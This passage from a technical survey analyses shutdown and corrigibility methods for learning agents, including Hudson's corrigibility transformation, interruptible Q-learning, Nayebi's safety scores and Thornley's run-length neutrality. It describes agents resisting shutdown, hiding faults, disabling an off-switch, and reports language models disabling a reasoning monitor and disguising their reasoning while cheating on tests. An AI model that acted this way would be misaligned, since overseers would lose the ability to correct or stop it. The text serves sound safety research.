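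Like those of MOPO and MOReL, RENEW's uncertainty estimates can miss a mistake that all the networks make. RENEW also corrects only the predicted transitions, so it would not repair a faulty reward predictor or value function.

### Pausing and resuming the agent

A designer could collect the missing data by treating some shutdowns as pauses. After each press, the operators would decide at random whether to restart the agent, with, say, a one-in-ten chance, and record what it earned if they did. In the earlier example of the jamming conveyor, the agent earns 12 points in every uninterrupted run. It would earn 4 in the resumed runs, which is the correct value for the days when the operator presses the button.

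If the agent seeks shutdown, random resumption would also keep an overestimate of V_c from persisting, because each extra shutdown in state B gives the operators another chance to discover that work there is worth 8 points, not 14.

The rules for paying the agent matter here. If it received its compensation when it paused and kept the payment after restarting, it would be paid twice for the same work. Suppose the operators pay only the agents they don't restart, and restart a fraction r of those they pause. The expected overpayment is then

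p × (1 − r) × g

When p is 0.5, r is 0.1 and g is 6, this is 2.7 points instead of 3, so restarting does little to weaken the motive directly. It helps mainly by correcting the estimate.

The number of restarts needed depends on how much the outcomes vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, estimating the average to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence takes about 16 restarts, and estimating it to within 1 point takes nearly 400. That many restarts might be practical for a state the agent visits daily, but a planner can also choose states where they would not be, such as a loading bay the agent has visited twice.

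Resumption also may not reproduce the future that the shutdown interrupted, since another robot might deliver the parcels during the pause. Operators would also be unwilling to restart an agent they had stopped because it was about to cause harm. If they restarted only the safe cases, the data would again be biased, and the estimates would be least reliable in the situations where shutdown matters most. Random restarts therefore seem best suited to routine shutdowns, or to tests in which a restarted agent can do little damage.

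### Rewarding a prediction instead of an outcome

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the reward so that an agent receives the same prediction whether it accepts or refuses shutdown. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of update, meaning any change to an agent's goal. The construction first gives the agent a way to refuse, without losing reward, updates that people send through an approved channel. An agent that wants to avoid an update then has no reason to take a detour or deceive anyone, since it would only lose reward by doing so.

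Every action now has two parts: a base action, such as driving to the loading bay, and a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives meanwhile. The reward for base action a in state s is

Q̂(s, a, refuse) + d if the agent accepts

Q̂(s, a, refuse) if the agent refuses

Here Q̂(s, a, refuse) is the predicted total ordinary reward if the agent takes action a, refuses any update during that action and keeps pursuing its ordinary goal. The bonus d can be any positive number. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, and it maximises only the immediate reward, with a discount factor of zero.

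Hudson proves that an agent with exact predictions will accept updates and, until the first update request, will perform as well on its ordinary goal as it would have without the change. A learned agent has to use estimates, and the effect of their errors depends on which choice the agent is making. Suppose d is 1 and the agent can go to state A or B. The estimated values are again 10 and 14 points, and the true values are 10 and 8.

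| Base action | True value | Reward for refusing | Reward for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Go to B | 8 | 14 | 15 |

The program computes B once and uses it for both options, so the 6-point error raises both rewards equally and accepting is still better than refusing by exactly 1 point. An error of any size would cancel in the same way. Errors in shutdown compensation don't cancel like this when the agent can foresee its true earnings.

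The chance of an update, p, doesn't affect these rewards either. The agent receives the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one comes, so it has no reason to cause one.

The error doesn't cancel between the two base actions. The agent goes to B, where it does less useful work, just as it did when planning and compensation shared one estimate. Such an error can also make the agent interfere with its button by mistake. Hiding its fault lowers the true value of the warehouse robot's work from 40 to 38. If the model overestimates the value of hiding the fault by more than 2 points and gets the alternative right, the robot hides it, even though it would have accepted a shutdown. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the update channel always causes the agent at least a small loss.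 With learned predictions, that loss would need to exceed the difference between the errors for the two actions.

### Early payment and a zero discount factor

Giving the reward early and making the agent short-sighted each remove one way to benefit from inflated predictions. An agent that changed its own predictor to produce higher numbers would not increase its reward for the current action, because it would already have received that reward. It would increase its later rewards, but with a discount factor of zero it gives them no weight. Hudson proves that this also holds for an agent that has mistakenly learned to value the reward signal itself, if it is still short-sighted.

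A discount factor of zero also stops the agent from going somewhere just because the predictor will give higher numbers there later. Suppose the agent is in a corridor, where the predictor correctly gives 8 points for going to B and 10 for going to A. But once the agent is in B, the predictor will give 14 for working there. An agent that added up its later rewards might go to B to collect the 14. Hudson's agent compares only the 8 and the 10, so it goes to A.

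This protection fails if the prediction in the corridor is already wrong. For instance, bootstrapping could raise it to 14 too. The agent then goes to B immediately, and neither early compensation nor short-sightedness prevents this. The prediction already includes a long future, so errors about later rewards still affect an agent that ignores those rewards.

The predictor must learn what happens after the agent refuses an update, even though training teaches the agent to accept. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing have the same consequences, so either choice provides data. When an update does arrive, Hudson suggests that the agent's choice to accept should at first take effect only with some probability. The agent refuses the remaining updates, and the predictor can learn from what follows. Like random restarts, this shows what happens without the update, but people have to let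 the agent ignore some of their requests during training. If the agent later accepts every request, the predictor stops receiving these data.

An extension for agents that build other machines is more sensitive to inflated predictions. It subtracts a fixed penalty whenever an agent builds a machine that would not accept updates, and the penalty must exceed the range of predicted values. Suppose a designer knows that true values vary by at most 40 points and sets the penalty at 50. If the predictor overestimates the value of building one such machine by 60 points, the agent may build it despite the penalty. The method also requires designers to know which actions create such machines.

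### Tests in gridworlds and language models

Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32 points. Each tile had a 90 percent chance of triggering a shutdown request, and only one was an approved channel. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button. The table shows the results over 64 training runs when only the approved tile was active.

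| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson's method | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reward | 8% | 86% | 0% |
| Extra 2 points for accepting | 8% | 84% | 0% |
| Extra 128 points for accepting | 9% | 83% | 0% |
| No ability to refuse | 2% | 0% | 80% |

The last row supports the decision to let agents refuse without penalty, because agents that couldn't refuse learned to disable the tile instead. The fourth row suggests that some comparison agents hadn't finished learning, since few accepted even when accepting earned 128 points, four times the value of the goal. Training had started from examples in which agents refused, and Hudson's method may have overcome this sooner because it gave a bonus for every accepting action, even when no request arrived.

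In the second world, agents earned points for picking any fruit. If they picked unripe fruit under supervision, they usually received an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. Agents trained with Hudson's method accepted between 95 and 98 percent of these updates, depending on how much fruit there was, while ordinary agents accepted about 5 percent. A large extra reward for accepting worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, at 96 percent, but only 74 percent of updates were accepted when fruit was scarce. Agents that couldn't refuse updates avoided supervised fruit.

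Hudson also tested three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it noticed. When they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 percent of cases on average. After Hudson changed the stated goal, they disabled it in 1 percent of cases, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 percent to 0.1 percent, but they still cheated about as often.

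This is weak evidence for the method itself. The models followed the new prompt's instruction to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", and no part of the experiment used a learned prediction as a reward. The gridworld agents did learn their predictions, but Hudson didn't make the predictor wrong on purpose or measure how its errors affected the choice of base action. One could test this by inflating its predictions in part of the maze. The agents should still accept shutdown there but go there too often.

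### Interruptions that need no payment

Q-learning, unlike Sarsa, needs no correction when an interruption changes the agent's policy but not its reward. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this case in 2016. Suppose the warehouse robot can reach its parcels through a corridor, for 40 points, or by a back route, for 38. Half the time, an operator in the corridor makes it drive to the charging bay instead, for 5 points. Q-learning values the corridor by the best action available there, which is carrying on to the parcels for 40 points. The forced trips teach the robot that driving to the bay is worth 5 points, but they don't change its estimate for carrying on. The robot therefore keeps using the corridor, as long as the operator lets it through often enough for it to learn that carrying on is worth 40. A method that averages the outcomes would value the corridor at 22.5 points (0.5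 × 40 + 0.5 × 5), and the robot would learn to take the back route.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a gridworld experiment by Jan Leike and colleagues that fits this analysis. Rainbow, a system based on Q-learning, allowed interruptions, but A2C, which trains its policy directly on the rewards it receives, learned to resist them.

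The result doesn't show what a planner would do. If the planner's world model predicts that the operator will send the robot to the bay half the time, the corridor is worth only 22.5 points in its plans, and the planner chooses the back route. Q-learning is unaffected by the operator only because it treats the forced trip as an action the robot might have chosen. If shutdown puts the robot in a separate state where it can no longer deliver parcels, the best action in that state is worth 5 points, and a robot trained with Q-learning will also learn to avoid the corridor. Hudson notes that the theory therefore requires states that include neither the agent nor the shutdown signals.

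Thornley and colleagues add that the method only prevents training from rewarding an agent for avoiding shutdown. The agent might still learn a goal that leads it to resist shutdown after training. An interruptible learning method therefore needs no estimated compensation during training, but it doesn't make a capable planner indifferent to a shutdown it can foresee.

### Separate rewards for obedience and work

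*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores. The first rewards it for waiting for human approval and penalises it for acting without approval or switching itself off. The others cover keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its ordinary task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores, with decreasing weights α₁ to α₅. The task score has a fixed limit B, so the designer can choose weights for which no success at the task outweighs a safety violation in the same round.

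This design resembles a fixed reward for obedience more than compensation, since no score depends on V_c − V_s. An inflated continuation value therefore can't inflate a shutdown payment. Errors in the five scores still matter, and Nayebi bounds their effect for an agent that acts once:

P(failure) ≤ (planning error + 4 × score error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

A failure means that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or takes an irreversible step. The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the amounts by which the safety weights exceed what they have to outweigh. Suppose the weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and every irreversible step receives the full penalty of 1. The margins are then 2.8, 2.8 and 0.8. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most about 10 percent.

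Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, which is an average, but both theorems assume that the error in the combined score stays below a limit in every possible history. The difference matters when a planner can choose the history. Suppose the learned score is wrong by 5 points in one test history out of 10,000 and correct in the rest. The mean-squared error is only 0.0025, but the score is off by 5 points every time a planner reaches the bad history. The theorems cover such a planner because they use the worst error, but a low average error on test data doesn't show that their condition holds.

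A wrong world model can also distort the score for keeping the off-switch working, because the agent computes that score from predicted states. The robot that cuts its button's cable on the way to the loading bay would receive no penalty if its model predicted that the cable would stay intact.

The bound for longer tasks is much weaker. Nayebi requires every margin to exceed

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ / (1 − γ)

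so that later rewards can't outweigh a violation now. The third margin is never larger than α₄, and the sum in brackets is always larger than 4α₄ because the weights decrease. The condition therefore implies that γ / (1 − γ) is less than 1/8, so the discount factor γ must be below 1/9. That corresponds to an effective horizon of less than 1.13 steps, when an agent that plans its afternoon needs hundreds.

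The bound also grows rapidly with the number of rounds. For T rounds, it contains the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

which is 168,421 for five rounds at a discount factor of 0.05. The errors would have to be tiny for the result to limit the probability of failure at all. Nayebi's separation of obedience from task value avoids the compensation error, but the theorem for longer tasks offers little assurance for an agent that plans far ahead. The agent also has to wait for approval before every action, which would be slow for much of the work that people want agents to do.

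### Neutrality about how long the agent runs

Thornley and colleagues propose agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a four-step run in which it collects more to one in which it collects less, but has no preference between any four-step run and any eight-step run. Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random. They argue that, under further conditions, such an agent will never give up anything to make its run longer or shorter, so it will have no reason to resist or seek shutdown.

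They trained simple agents to behave this way in gridworlds with coins. In one, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The agent plays several runs and can't tell which run it is in. For collecting a coin of value c in run i, it receives

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c / m

Here N is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of possible lengths, λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the chosen length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the short length in its first run. Repeating that length in the second run multiplies its reward by 0.95, while switching to the long one multiplies it by 1.05. Because the agent doesn't know which run it is in, it can't alternate, and the best policy is to choose each length half the time.

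Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses all the lengths equally often and collects as much as possible within each. Their agents learned to do both, and didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins well.

A trained agent of this kind receives no compensation at shutdown, so a planner has no V̂_c − V̂_s to inflate. A wrong world model can still make the agent misjudge which of two equally long plans is better. Learned values could also enter through m, which researchers can calculate exactly in a small gridworld but would have to estimate for a complicated task. Suppose the estimate of m for long runs is a third too low, so that a perfect long run scores 1.5 instead of 1. With two runs and λ at 0.9, the best policy is then to choose the long run every time. An error in estimated values could therefore teach the agent to prefer longer runs,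 although a smaller λ would counteract this more strongly.

Hudson objects that agents of this type treat surviving a shutdown command as certain even when it is very unlikely. Suppose an operator tells the warehouse robot to shut down, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the command fails. The robot can wait where it is or drive back toward the parcels. Both are equally good if it is about to stop, but driving back is better if it keeps running. An agent that compares only runs of equal length might therefore drive back, however unlikely it is to keep running, though it wouldn't be trying to prevent the shutdown.

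Thorstad objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. In his example, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the longer run offers far more coins. With 1 coin in the short run and 100 in the long one, the neutral agent collects 50.5 coins on average and the ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

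Thornley and colleagues partly answer this objection by explaining why they measure success separately for each run length. If they counted all coins equally, the best agent would always choose the longer run. They want to remove that preference because an advanced agent that had it might resist shutdown. They also argue that an agent in the real world would rarely face a direct choice between run lengths. Most of its actions would lead to several possible lengths, and it wouldn't choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown if resisting had a downside.

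That reply reduces the worry about random behaviour, but the agent still loses some performance. Suppose the warehouse robot must give up one delivery to recharge, and a flat battery counts as a shutdown. A neutral robot has no reason to skip that delivery for a longer run, even if recharging would allow 40 more deliveries. Designers could handle recharging separately, but they would have to identify every other case in which they wanted the agent to keep itself running. Compensation avoids this loss because the agent still values a longer run in which it can do more work, but compensation relies on V̂_c.
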